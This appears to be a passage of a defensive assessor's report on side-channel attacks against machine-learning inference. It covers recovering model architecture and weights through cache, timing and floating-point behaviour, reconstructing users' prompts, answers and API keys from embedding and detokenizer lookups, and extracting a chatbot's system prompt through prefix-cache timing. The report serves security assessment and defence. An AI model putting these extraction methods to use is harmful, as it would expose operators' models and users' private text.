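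Neither result shows that the architecture is safe, because the measurements cover only the original attack. A determined attacker would adapt, for instance by learning the decoy's pattern and subtracting it. The slowdown of 33% to 47% is also large for a defense that hides a sequence of layers.

### Compiled models and language models

Later attacks removed some of the requirements of Cache Telepathy and DeepRecon. Liu and Srivastava (2020) presented GANRED, which uses Prime+Probe and needs neither shared memory nor an analysis of the victim's library. It builds a copy of the network step by step and compares the copy's processor cache use with the victim's. They claim that it finds the exact structure instead of a list of candidates, and that the effort grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

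Compiled models can also leak their architecture, though at first they seemed not to. A deep-learning compiler turns a model into a standalone program with its own matrix code, so the attacker has no shared library to watch and no standard loops to study in advance. The compiler may also optimise the same layer differently in different models, which defeats GANRED's comparison. However, Liu, Yuan and colleagues found in *DeepCache* (2024) that these optimisations create a new signal. The compiler fits the loop structure to each layer's size, and that structure leaves a repeating pattern in the processor cache.

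Their attack, also called DeepCache, needs a collection of layers that the attacker has compiled and recorded beforehand. One neural network is trained to recognise the repeating pattern despite noise, and another detects where each repetition ends. The attacker then searches the collection for the closest match. The researchers built the collection from 30 image networks and tested the attack on two others, VGG16 and ResNet18, each compiled with both TVM and Glow.

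With Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, DeepCache identified every layer type and size in three of the four programs. In the fourth, ResNet18 compiled with TVM, it identified 95.2% of the types and 92.6% of the sizes. The test networks have only 21 and 23 operations, so one mistake lowers the score for types by four or five percentage points. Attacks on the first-level cache did worse, identifying 72% to 96% of the sizes. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of cache sets in the last level, which record more of what the program does. The recovered sizes reduced the possible ways to connect the layers from more than ten million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

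Cache Telepathy, DeepRecon and DeepCache all tested image networks, so their accuracy figures don't carry over to language models. Mohammadi and colleagues list threats to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as a subject for future research. The mechanism should still partly apply, because transformers also consist largely of matrix multiplications. With the OpenBLAS block sizes above, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would need 16 middle passes and 171 copies from the second matrix. The number of copies would put the number of outputs between 4,081 and 4,104. During prefill, m is the number of tokens processed together, so the same trace could reveal the length of the prompt. During decode, m is 1 for a single user, and libraries often switch to different code, which an attacker would have to analyse separately.

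A mixture-of-experts model would probably reveal how many experts it uses per token, since each adds its own multiplications. The total number of experts is harder to learn from one run, because a short text may not activate some of them. These are inferences from how the software works, and an assessor can test them by comparing traces of two versions of the model that differ only in the width of one layer or the number of experts.

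### What a leaked architecture is worth

A competitor who learns an undisclosed design saves the cost of developing it but still has to train the network. The greater danger is often that knowing the design helps an attacker carry out another attack. An attacker can copy a model through its public interface by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on the answers, which works better when the substitute has the same architecture as the model. Attacks that determine whether a particular record was in the training data also commonly start with knowledge of the architecture.

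Hong and colleagues propose an attack, which they did not carry out, on a virus scanner that relies on a neural network. A malicious browser extension could observe the scanner's processor cache use and infer the network's design. The attacker could then train a similar network and use it to adjust malware offline, without dropping suspicious files on the victim's machine.

The architecture can also reveal a model's origin. Many companies retrain only the last few layers of a public model, so an attacker who recognises the original can download most of the company's weights. The architecture is less conclusive for language models, because many fine-tuned versions share the same one and the trace does not distinguish them. The attacker can still learn which base model's weights to use in an attack such as SparSEEty.

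The architecture does not contain the weights. Hong and colleagues varied the inputs and parameters and found that TensorFlow's matrix multiplication ran the same code each time, so recovering weight values requires a different kind of attack.

A model's owner can use the same leak to detect stolen copies. Lou and colleagues build a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, into the architecture using neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design. The owner fixes some of the operations and connections according to a secret key, and the search chooses the rest. To check a suspicious product, the owner runs it, records its processor cache trace and looks for the fixed parts. Encryption doesn't prevent this check, so the method could identify a stolen model inside an enclave.

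Such a watermark survives retraining of the weights, and Lou and colleagues report that it also survives reordered operations and useless additions. It doesn't protect against a thief who uses the stolen model to train a network of a different design. The owner also has to run a program on the same hardware as the suspect model, which is easy with software sold to the public but difficult with a competitor's cloud service.

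### Conditions that stop the attacks

Turning off memory sharing between the attacker and the victim stops DeepRecon and the Flush+Reload version of Cache Telepathy, but not Prime+Probe attacks. Prime+Probe recovered VGG-16 as well as Flush+Reload did under OpenBLAS, and GANRED and DeepCache both use it.

Running the model on a dedicated machine prevents attacks from other programs on the same hardware. If that is too expensive, the operator can divide the last-level cache between programs, which Yan and colleagues expect to block interference between attacker and victim. The two must also run on different cores, because DeepCache still recovered most of the model's design through the first-level cache.

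Changing the matrix code helps only for a time. Yan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to stop using blocks, because performance would suffer badly. They found that a simpler blocking scheme would make the attack only slightly harder. They also suggest quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits. A quantised matrix takes up fewer bytes but has the same number of rows and columns, so the library makes fewer passes only if it also switches to larger blocks. The exact dimensions of matrices smaller than the block size do stay hidden, but a large model has few of these.

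Background noise is the weakest protection. Hong and colleagues found that DeepRecon's errors fell in different places in each of ten runs, so an attacker can remove them by combining runs. An assessor should therefore test over as many requests as an attacker could observe between model updates.

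## Checking whether the weights leak

Ordinary matrix multiplication can reveal the size of a layer but not the values of its weights. To learn a weight's value, an attacker needs an operation whose execution path or duration depends on its input, and that input must depend on the weight.

Neural networks contain a few such operations. Some activation functions take a shortcut when the result would be very large or very small. Some processors are slower with numbers extremely close to zero, and at least one matrix unit is faster with zeros. An attacker who controls the network's input can adjust it until the behaviour changes, then calculate the weight from the input that caused the change.

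The check matters for any model with private weights, including an open model with a private adapter. The attacks described here all worked on small networks, so the assessor's main task is to find out which of the conditions those attacks needed are also present in a larger deployment.

### From a branch to a weight

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on neural networks inside Intel SGX enclaves. The attacker is a malicious host that can single-step the enclave and send the network any numbers as input.

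The leak is in the exponential function, eˣ, which software uses to compute common activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. The version in SGX's standard library can return in 11 ways, depending on its input. For inputs above 88.72168, the result is too large for the number format (overflow), and the function returns after 17 instructions. For inputs below about −103.97, the result is too small (underflow), and it returns after 18. Ordinary inputs take many more instructions because the function has to compute the result.

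Single-stepping shows the host which page each instruction is on, but not its exact address. The page is enough, because the exponential function and the code that calls it are on different pages. The host counts the instructions between page changes, which gives it a separate count for every neuron in the layer.

A single count reveals only a range, such as "above 88.72168". The exact information comes from the border between two ranges. Suppose the enclave multiplies the attacker's input by a hidden constant c and passes the product to the exponential function. The attacker looks for the input at which the count changes, using a binary search: each run tests the middle of the remaining interval and rules out half of it. If the change occurs at an input of 3.2164, then

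c = 88.72168 / 3.2164 ≈ 27.584

A real neuron has several weights and a bias. If the attacker sets every input except the first to zero, the border gives

i₁ × w₁ + b = 88.72168

This equation has two unknowns, the weight w₁ and the bias b, so the attacker needs another one. Say the neuron crosses the upper border at an input of 178.04 and the lower border at −207.34:

178.04 × w₁ + b = 88.72

−207.34 × w₁ + b = −103.97

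Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.38 × w₁ = 192.69, so w₁ = 0.5 and b = −0.3. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns and needs 12 equations. These equations can't all use the same border, because if the right-hand side were always 88.72168, zero weights and a bias of 88.72168 would satisfy every equation, and the attacker could not determine the real weights.

The attacker also has to know the sign of each weight before searching. To find it, the attacker makes one input large and keeps the others small. Overflow means the weight is positive, and underflow means it is negative. If neither occurs, the attacker makes the input ten times larger and tries again.

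### What the experiments recovered

Spielman and colleagues trained a network to predict insurance costs from 11 inputs and ran it in an enclave, using a version of TensorFlow for small devices. The first layer has 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, for a total of 1,200 parameters. Each neuron uses the exponential function as its activation function, an unusual choice that makes the leak easier to study.

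They also attacked a smaller network that multiplies two numbers. Its first layer has four neurons that use the more common sigmoid function. The attack used a branch in TensorFlow's own sigmoid code, which returns 1 immediately if the input is above about 16.6 and takes another path if the input is below −9.

The attack recovered every first-layer parameter of both networks, with errors that depend on how long each binary search runs:

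| Search steps per equation | Insurance network: average error | Insurance network: largest error | Multiplication network: average error | Multiplication network: largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8% | 450% | 7% | 80% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 26% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 55 | 0.04% | 15% | 0.003% | 0.04% |

About 20 queries per parameter were therefore enough for an average error below 1% in the insurance network, but at least one parameter was still far off. Spielman and colleagues suspect rounding problems, especially with very small weights. Adding three extra equations per neuron cut the largest error by 28% at 25 steps. They report two different precisions after 55 steps, more than five decimal places in the introduction and at least three in the results. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with a largest error of 15%.

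The number of runs is

queries = parameters per neuron × neurons × search steps

For the insurance network, that is 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs, or 66,000 with 55 steps instead of 20, plus a few to find the signs. A sample log records 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that speed, the attack would take between 4.5 and 12 hours, which is practical for a host that can run the enclave undisturbed.

Spielman and colleagues compare their enclave attack with an older one by Tramèr and colleagues, which trains a substitute on the model's outputs. They say the older attack needs about 100 queries per parameter, but a 2022 paper by several of the same researchers describes it as needing only two, so any reduction in queries is uncertain. The enclave attack's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need the outputs.

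### Why the deeper layers held out

The first layer is the easiest to attack because the attacker sets its inputs directly. To attack the second layer, the attacker has to control the first layer's outputs. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can choose the outputs they want and calculate the input that produces them.

The activation function limits the range of sums in the next layer. A sigmoid neuron always outputs a number between 0 and 1. In the multiplication network, four sigmoid neurons feed each neuron in the second layer, so if the weights are around 1, the sum can't go far above 4 plus the bias and never reaches the border at 16.6.

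The exponential function has six more borders between about −1.04 and 1.04, which the second layer's sums can reach. Spielman and colleagues scanned for them and found 35 border points for the layer's first neuron, although only five equations were needed to solve for its four weights and bias. But the function behaves the same way on both sides of zero, so they could not tell whether each border was positive or negative and could not solve the equations. The experiment shows that the second layer leaks some information, but it did not recover that layer's weights. With more neurons per layer, the sums can grow larger, which makes the deeper layers easier to attack.

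An attacker who can see the model's outputs could estimate the missing weights by training. Spielman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, copying the recovered weights into an identical network, keeping them fixed and training only the rest.

### Which software contains such branches

Spielman and colleagues then examined the activation functions in several machine-learning frameworks. In the table, "leaks" means they found branches or memory accesses that depend on the data.

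| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow for small devices, in SGX, unoptimised | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| The same, with default optimisation | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
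| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

One of these ratings is doubtful. Spielman and colleagues rate TensorFlow's exponential function as safe, but they also say that it calls the standard Linux library, whose exponential function they describe as highly dependent on its input.

The larger frameworks did better mainly because they use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and are slower when the code branches. Their developers chose this design for speed, not security, and small changes can undo the protection. PyTorch's softmax function avoids branches only if it detects that the processor supports the necessary vector instructions. In an SGX enclave, the host typically supplies that information, so it can make the library fall back on code that leaks. When ReLU was compiled without optimisation, the compiler produced a branch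 whose paths for positive and negative inputs differed by a single instruction, which single-stepping can detect.

An assessor should test the compiled program that will be deployed, because reading the source code isn't enough to tell whether it leaks. A simple test is to run each activation function on values from about −110 to 110, including many close to zero, and count the instructions executed. If the count varies with the value, the function leaks information about that value to anyone who can single-step it. Performance counters may expose the same difference. An equal count doesn't prove the function is safe, because the same instruction can take longer with some values than with others. Constant-time replacements exist, but an assessor has to test those too.

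### Slow arithmetic near zero

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision is about 1.175 × 10⁻³⁸. Positive numbers below that are called subnormal, and many processors handle them more slowly.

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*, Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020) used this delay to recover weights. On an Intel i7-7700, multiplying two ordinary numbers took 10 clock cycles if the result was also ordinary and 124 if it was subnormal. The attacker shrinks one input until the multiplication slows down. If that happens at an input of 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷, the weight's magnitude is 1.175 × 10⁻³⁸ divided by 2.35 × 10⁻³⁷, or 0.05.

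The attacker sees only the time for a whole layer. With 50 neurons, that time rises in 50 steps as the input shrinks, and each step reveals the size of one weight. Additions can also be slow near the subnormal range, which lets the attacker work out which weights belong to the same neuron and whether they have the same sign. The attacker gets the actual signs and the biases from the network's output.

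This method also works on the deeper layers, as long as they use ReLU. Because ReLU outputs zero for any negative number, the attacker can switch off most of a layer's neurons and set the remaining ones to chosen values. Gongye and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, three layers of 50, 50 and 10 neurons, and 42,310 parameters in total. In less than an hour, they built a copy that classified 96.04% of the test images correctly, the same as the original. They report an accuracy of about 99.9% for the first layer's parameters but give no separate figures for the other layers.

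The attack's weak point is timing. It assumes a program without parallelism and an attacker who can time each layer precisely. Gongye and colleagues suggest that observing the processor cache or measuring power could provide these timings, but they did not demonstrate it. The difference of 114 cycles lasts only about 30 nanoseconds, which a client across a network could hardly detect. Spielman and colleagues add that the paper doesn't say whether the attack works on real machine-learning libraries.

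Simpler chips can also leak weights through the timing of arithmetic on ordinary numbers. *Leaky Nets* (2021) exploited a small microcontroller whose multiplication time depended on the digits of the two numbers. On a server, the check is whether the software turns off subnormal numbers, a defence Gongye and colleagues propose, though it loses some accuracy.

### Floating-point settings controlled from outside

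A processor has settings that determine how it rounds floating-point results and whether it stops the program when a result is too small or too large. An enclave should reset these settings whenever an outside program calls it. In *Faulty Point Unit* (2020), Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues examined seven software packages that run programs in SGX enclaves and found that five did not reset them properly.

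An attacker can therefore set the processor to stop on very small results and then call the enclave with a chosen input. If the enclave stops, the product of the input and the secret weight was below the limit. A binary search over inputs again finds the border. Unlike the attack on activation functions, this works even in code without branches, and it doesn't require control of the operating system. In a test with 1,000 random secrets between 0 and 1, the attack needed 1,040 calls per secret and was wrong by at most 0.000004.

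In an extended version, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) applied the method to two toy networks. The enclave stops at the first result outside the limits, so the attacker can find only the largest and smallest weights for each input. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons has two weights per input, so the attack recovered all four. For a flower classifier with four inputs and four hidden neurons, it recovered 8 of the 16 weights in the first layer. It did not recover the biases or the signs of the weights.

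Intel has since corrected its software in version 2.8 of its SGX development kit, Microsoft has done so in version 0.10.0 of Open Enclave, and two other suppliers have also corrected theirs. Alder and colleagues found that the first corrections in two of the packages were incomplete, so an assessor should compare the exact version in use with the fixed ones.

### Zeros in Intel's matrix unit

Recent Intel server processors have a dedicated matrix multiplication unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which is more relevant to current models than the older arithmetic that Gongye and colleagues studied. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) report in *THOR* that the attack on subnormal numbers no longer works on AMX. However, they found a different leak, in which the unit runs faster when its inputs contain zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles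 when none of the numbers were zero and 38,747 when all of them were.

The attacker is an ordinary program on the same server that sends queries to the model and times the replies. It sends the queries in pairs, one with a random pattern of zeros and non-zero numbers and the other with the reverse pattern. A non-zero input slows the multiplication only if its weight is also non-zero. The attacker records which query in each pair takes longer and, over many pairs, learns which weights are zero. The attack found all the zeros among 64 weights of a single-layer network in 50 minutes, and Intel confirmed the findings.

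The attack shows which weights are zero but not the values of the others, and a conventional model has few weights that are exactly zero. The attack is more of a concern for pruned models, in which developers have set many weights to zero to save computation. It is also slow, taking 50 minutes to check 64 weights. At that rate, a single matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights would take about 25 years. The timing difference was only clearly measurable when the unit had been idle for a while, so a busy server would probably hide it. Dizani and colleagues argue that running the model in an enclave wouldn't help, because the unit's timing stays the same.

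### How far these results carry

Spielman and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the enclave's program and the network's architecture but not its parameters. This is the easiest of their conditions to meet, because many companies run open-source inference software, and the architecture may be public or leak through the processor cache.

Restrictions on the input are a greater obstacle. If the service scales every input to between −1 and 1 and no weight is larger than 1, the sum in the insurance network can't exceed 11 plus the bias. The attacker then can't force an overflow at 88.72 and has to scan for the borders near zero. Spielman and colleagues expect such scaling to allow only partial recovery, and Alder and colleagues report the same limitation in their own attack. The service has to scale the inputs inside the TEE, because a malicious host can bypass any scaling done outside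 it.

Whether the host can single-step depends on the hardware and its settings. Intel's AEX-Notify extension prevents the host from counting instructions one by one, but only on recent processors and in enclaves that turn it on. It doesn't stop page-fault tracking. Researchers have also single-stepped confidential virtual machines on AMD SEV and Intel TDX, so Spielman and colleagues expect their method to work there, though they tested it only on SGX.

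Outside a TEE, a malicious host doesn't need any of this because it can read the weights from memory. The remaining concern is a co-located attacker, who might be able to see the same branches through the processor cache. Spielman and colleagues think a sufficiently precise cache attack might work if adapted to cope with the noise, but they don't demonstrate one.

A larger network takes longer to attack, but an assessor shouldn't rely on size alone for protection. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons would need 4,097 × 4,096 × 20 queries, or about 336 million. Even at the speed of the small test network, that would take seven years. But this formula is for an attacker who works on one neuron at a time, and every run gives the counts for all of them. If each run could advance the search for every neuron at once, about 82,000 runs would be enough, though nobody has shown how to do this.

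### Why language models don't fit directly

Nobody appears to have published a software-only attack in 2026 that recovers the weights of a transformer. Recent attacks on language models extract text instead: *SparSEEty* tracks pages, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic emissions. None of the experiments on weights described above used a language model, so the following reasons are inferences from how transformers work.

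A language model normally accepts only tokens, and each token selects a fixed row of the embedding table. The attacker can choose among perhaps 32,000 rows but can't set an input to an arbitrary value, such as one halfway between two others, so a binary search is impossible. If two prompts fall on opposite sides of a border, the attacker learns only that the border lies somewhere between them. This gives an inequality, which constrains the weights much less than an equation would. Longer prompts offer a huge number of combinations, and it is an open question whether enough inequalities would determine the weights.

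Transformers also normalise their activations, rescaling the numbers to a standard size before each main step. Making the input larger therefore doesn't make the sums larger, so the attacker loses the simplest way to reach the high borders but can still reach those near zero. Softmax gives the attacker little extra help, because the usual code first subtracts the largest number from all the others, and the exponential function never receives a large positive input.

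These obstacles are weaker if a service accepts numeric input. Some systems let clients send embedding vectors directly, which gives an attacker much finer control over the first layer's input. Image and audio models also take numeric input, although usually within a fixed range. An assessor should look for such interfaces, including internal ones that a malicious host could call.

A private adapter may be more exposed than the weights of a whole model. *Kraken* (2026) notes that an attacker may not need to extract all the weights when a company has adapted an open model with LoRA, a method that changes only a small subset of them. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% as many. The attacker can also calculate everything before the first adapted layer, because those weights are public. This makes deeper layers less difficult to attack,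 but the attacker still needs an operation that leaks and can still send only tokens.

The attacks described so far rely on branches, timing or floating-point exceptions, but *HyperTheft* (2024), which SparSEEty cites, targets the weights of networks in TEEs by observing how their encrypted memory changes. A model without leaky activation functions could still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

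### Physical measurements

An attacker who can measure a chip's power use doesn't need a branch or a slow instruction, because the power depends on the bits that the chip processes. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one first-layer weight on a microcontroller. They succeeded 99% of the time with 171 power traces, after recording 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board. Whole networks are far harder to recover. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an ideal attacker with noise-free measurements, who needed fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key but about 5,000 to build a working copy of an eight-layer image network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For the 21-layer ResNet-18, even 200,000 were not enough. The data varies less between inputs in deeper layers, which makes candidate weights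 harder to tell apart, and rounding can make different weights produce the same sum. An approximate copy takes far fewer traces than an exact one, but with realistic noise even the first layer needed more than ten million. Physical attacks are therefore mainly a concern for devices in customers' hands, where an attacker has the time and access to collect so many measurements.

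## Checking whether prompts and answers leak

On a machine without a TEE, the operator can read users' text directly from memory, so the observers to check are another program on the same machine and a remote client who sees only response times. Leaks through tokenizer lookups and skipped neurons matter mainly when the host is malicious and memory encryption stops it from reading the text directly.

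### Reading tokens from the embedding table

Gao and colleagues turned the embedding-table leak, in which a cached row identifies a token, into a complete eavesdropping attack. The attacker needs a program on the victim's machine, permission to read the model file, and knowledge of how that file lays out the table. The attack also requires the inference software to look up embeddings on the CPU. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or have the inference software's code.

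An attacker can work out the order of the answer's tokens from the times of the lookups. On the test machine, the model produced about 100 tokens per second during decode, so genuine cache hits came about every 10 milliseconds. Prefill causes a dense burst of hits, which marks the start of a request and separates the prompt from the answer. The order within the burst is scrambled, so "the tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant" look the same.

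The trace also contains errors, which the regular timing of decode helps to correct. A missed token leaves a gap of about 20 milliseconds, and a false hit usually falls between two regular ones. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to read the tokens together with the gaps, fill in missing words and delete false ones. They made its training data from ordinary text by assigning the tokens evenly spaced times, removing some at random and inserting others, so the attacker doesn't need training data from the victim's machine. A second language model puts the prompt's tokens in order, using the reconstructed answer as context because an answer often repeats part of the question.

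Gao and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Falcon 3, Mistral and Phi-3.5-mini. They ran the models in llama.cpp on a desktop with an Intel 13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card.

| Average over all tests | Answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 165 | 24 |
| Character similarity | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Similarity of meaning | 98.7% | 98.0% |
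| Private content exposed | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Character similarity falls with the number of single-character corrections that the reconstruction needs. Similarity of meaning compares numerical summaries of the two texts. The last row counts reconstructions that score above 77% for meaning, the level at which most of 100 survey participants said that a reconstruction captured the private content. (The paper's abstract gives the two scores for meaning the other way round.)

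The prompt results apply mainly to short prompts. For prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, character similarity fell to between 32% and 34%, because the number of possible token orders grows so quickly with length. The reconstructed prompts still had much the same meaning as the originals, and much of that meaning comes from the answer. In a separate test, a language model given only the reconstructed answer exposed the private content of 95.8% of prompts, compared with 99.7% when it was also given the prompt's tokens. Hiding the prompt's lookups would therefore help little if the answer still leaked.

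Doing the embedding lookup on the GPU closes this channel. Gao and colleagues attacked ten inference programs. They succeeded against all ten when the model ran on the central processor, and against nine when it ran on a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which looked up embeddings on the GPU. Weiss and colleagues, writing more than a year later, say that the embedding table normally stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there. The two accounts conflict, perhaps because the software has changed, so an assessor should check where the deployed version does the lookup.

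A defender can also stop the inference software from mapping the model file into shared memory. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used about 32% more memory when two or more copies of the model ran at once. The operating system's page deduplication also has to be off, because it can restore the sharing.

### Why an attacker misses tokens

Gao and colleagues monitored every row of the table. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used the same kind of leak but monitored only a few hundred rows at a time. Their results show how tokens go undetected.

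The spy program checks the rows one after another. When the model uses a row, that row stays in the processor cache only briefly before other data displaces it, and the program misses the token if it doesn't check the row in that time. A longer list of rows covers more of the vocabulary but takes longer to check. A read from main memory took about 370 clock cycles, so a round of 1,000 rows takes at least 370,000 cycles, or about 0.12 milliseconds at 3 GHz. In a test with a small model, the program missed about 5% of the tokens for every 0.1 milliseconds it spent recording a hit. The best compromise was a list of about 200 rows.

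For English text, Adiletta and Sunar used a list of the most frequent words in film dialogue and recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B. That percentage overstates how much the attacker learns, because the most frequent words are ones like "the" and "to", and the list lacks most of the names and technical terms that make a text sensitive.

API keys are more exposed. An API key is a password that a program uses to access an online service, and users sometimes paste one into a prompt when they ask for code. The keys in this experiment were random strings of hexadecimal digits. The tokenizer splits such strings into pieces from a fairly small set, so the attacker can cover most of them with a short list. If the key appears again, the attacker drops the rows already found and monitors others instead.

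| Rows monitored | Appearances needed for 50% of the key | For 80% | For the whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 66 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

An attacker who recovers part of a key can sometimes guess the rest. A random key of this format has 122 unknown bits, so recovering 80% of them leaves about 24, or roughly 20 million possibilities. That is too many to try against a service that limits failed logins, but few enough to try quickly if the attacker can test guesses offline.

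Gao and colleagues probably missed fewer tokens because they divided the rows among several threads, so they could return to each row sooner. They also used a language model to repair gaps, which Adiletta and Sunar suggest only as a future improvement. The repair explains only part of the difference, since the character similarity of the answers in Gao and colleagues' attack fell by about 10 percentage points without it. This comparison is rough because the machines and measures also differ.

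Adiletta and Sunar's attacker must run on the same processor as the victim, share the memory that holds the model file and know the file's layout. The model ran on a GPU, and they suspect that the leak arose because Nvidia's software kept synchronised copies of the table in both GPU and CPU memory. A simpler explanation, based on Gao and colleagues' finding, is that llama.cpp, the victim in both studies, did the table lookup on the CPU by default.

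### Detokenization

To learn the answer, Weiss and colleagues attack the detokenizer, which reads each token's own table entry in the order the tokens appear in the answer. Every answer a person reads must go through this step, even if the whole model runs on a GPU.

This removes several requirements of the earlier attacks. The attacker doesn't need shared access to the model's data or an embedding table on the central processor, and doesn't have to know which model is running. The detokenizer's code must be in shared memory, but that is the default for common libraries. In exchange, the attacker takes on three new requirements:

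- The spy program must run on the same physical core as the victim, which requires simultaneous multithreading.
- The attacker must be able to send the model prompts in order to learn which signal belongs to which token.
- The model must keep running in the same process afterwards.

The attack recovers only answers. It is also much less precise than Flush+Reload on the embedding table, because the attacker sees only which sets of the first-level processor cache the detokenizer uses. If the table is a simple list, the set for token number t is

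set = ⌊(t × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋

where E is the size of an entry in bytes, 4,096 the size of a page and 64 the size of a cache line. The brackets mean rounding down. The result is a number from 0 to 63. If each lookup touches one set, a perfect observation gives at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while identifying a token takes about 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 17 with 128,000.

Real observations are less informative. Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a token from a single trace, but it was right less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate a sequence of groups into text. The model reconstructs the text in segments of 32 tokens, using each segment as context for the next.

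The tests used a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors, two tokenizer libraries, and two models with different vocabulary sizes. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original or, for code, did the same job. The table gives the range of success rates across machines and libraries.

| Text | Phi-3-mini (32,000 tokens), first segment | Phi-3-mini, full answer | Llama 3 (128,000 tokens), first segment | Llama 3, full answer |
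|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 55–62% | 84–87% | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | 64–85% | 90–93% | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Program code | 85–90% | 88–96% | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Llama 3 was harder to attack because its larger vocabulary puts more tokens in each cache set. Medical advice and code were usually easier to attack than general chat because their wording varies less.

The judge was lenient enough to pass a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi, presumably because the list of symptoms was correct. An attacker would have learned the symptoms but not the illnesses. An assessor who repeats this test should check names, diagnoses and numbers separately. Scoring a language model that writes typical answers without seeing any traces would also help for comparison, since medical answers tend to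 resemble one another.

The success rates in the table are also higher than in live use. Weiss and colleagues recorded traces for individual tokens and then combined them to match existing texts. When they attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on the user's computer, the success rate for first segments was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. The success rate was also lower on a newer laptop processor, Intel's i9-13950HX, at 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3. These rates are still serious for an assistant that handles private messages all day.

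The attacker learned the signals in about 6 minutes by sending 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat chosen tokens, and reached a success rate of 55%. Using 7,650 ordinary prompts, which would attract less attention, took about 3 hours and reached 53%. Many local model servers accept requests from any program on the machine, so requiring a password for each program would make it harder to learn the signals.

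Restarting the model or rearranging the table forces the attacker to learn the signals again, but this takes only 6 minutes, so a daily restart would achieve little. Turning off simultaneous multithreading stops the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%, which few owners of personal computers would accept.

### What a remote client can learn from a prefix cache

If users share a prefix cache, a remote client can time replies to test guesses about what others have written. The cache holds keys and values, the intermediate results that the model calculates for every token during prefill. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts that begin with the same text have the same keys and values for that text. When a new prompt begins with cached text, the server can skip that part of the calculation.

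*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* includes an estimate of the time saved. Processing one token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations, and an Nvidia A100 performs up to 312 trillion per second:

14 × 10⁹ / (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

Loading the stored result takes about 0.00035 milliseconds and, for a model with 70 billion parameters, saves about 0.45 milliseconds per token. That difference is hard to measure across the internet but feasible to measure on a company's internal network, where the researchers tested the attack.

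An attacker can try to recover a chatbot's secret system prompt one token at a time. The attacker first uses the chatbot normally, which puts the system prompt into the prefix cache. A language model trained on similar prompts then suggests the next token, and the attacker sends the text recovered so far with that token added. A fast reply confirms the guess. If the reply is slow, the attacker tries another token. Guessing token by token avoids a search through all possible prompts.

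With one measurement per guess, the attack detected 88% of matches and raised a false alarm for 10% of non-matches. With ten measurements per guess, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%. The attacker also times a comparison prompt that can't match, to cancel out changes in the server's speed, so each guess takes 20 queries. Finding the correct token took an average of 5.57 guesses, or about 111 queries. The end-to-end attack had a success rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 4%.

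The 89% refers to individual tokens, not complete prompts. The researchers attacked 200 system prompts, and even in the more successful half they recovered an average of only about 12 tokens. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. The language model's ability to suggest the right token limited how much they recovered, so a better model would recover more. The attacker also needs the same tokenizer as the victim's model and a collection of prompts similar to the victim's.

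Long documents are much easier to detect because the time saved on each token adds up. At 0.045 milliseconds per token, a match of 12,000 tokens saves about half a second. The researchers built an application that summarises documents through the Chinese company DeepSeek's public service, then tested whether one user could tell which documents another had uploaded. Over the internet, they were 89% accurate, with 5% false alarms. The attacker must already have a copy of the document, but knowing that a law firm is studying a particular contract can still be valuable.

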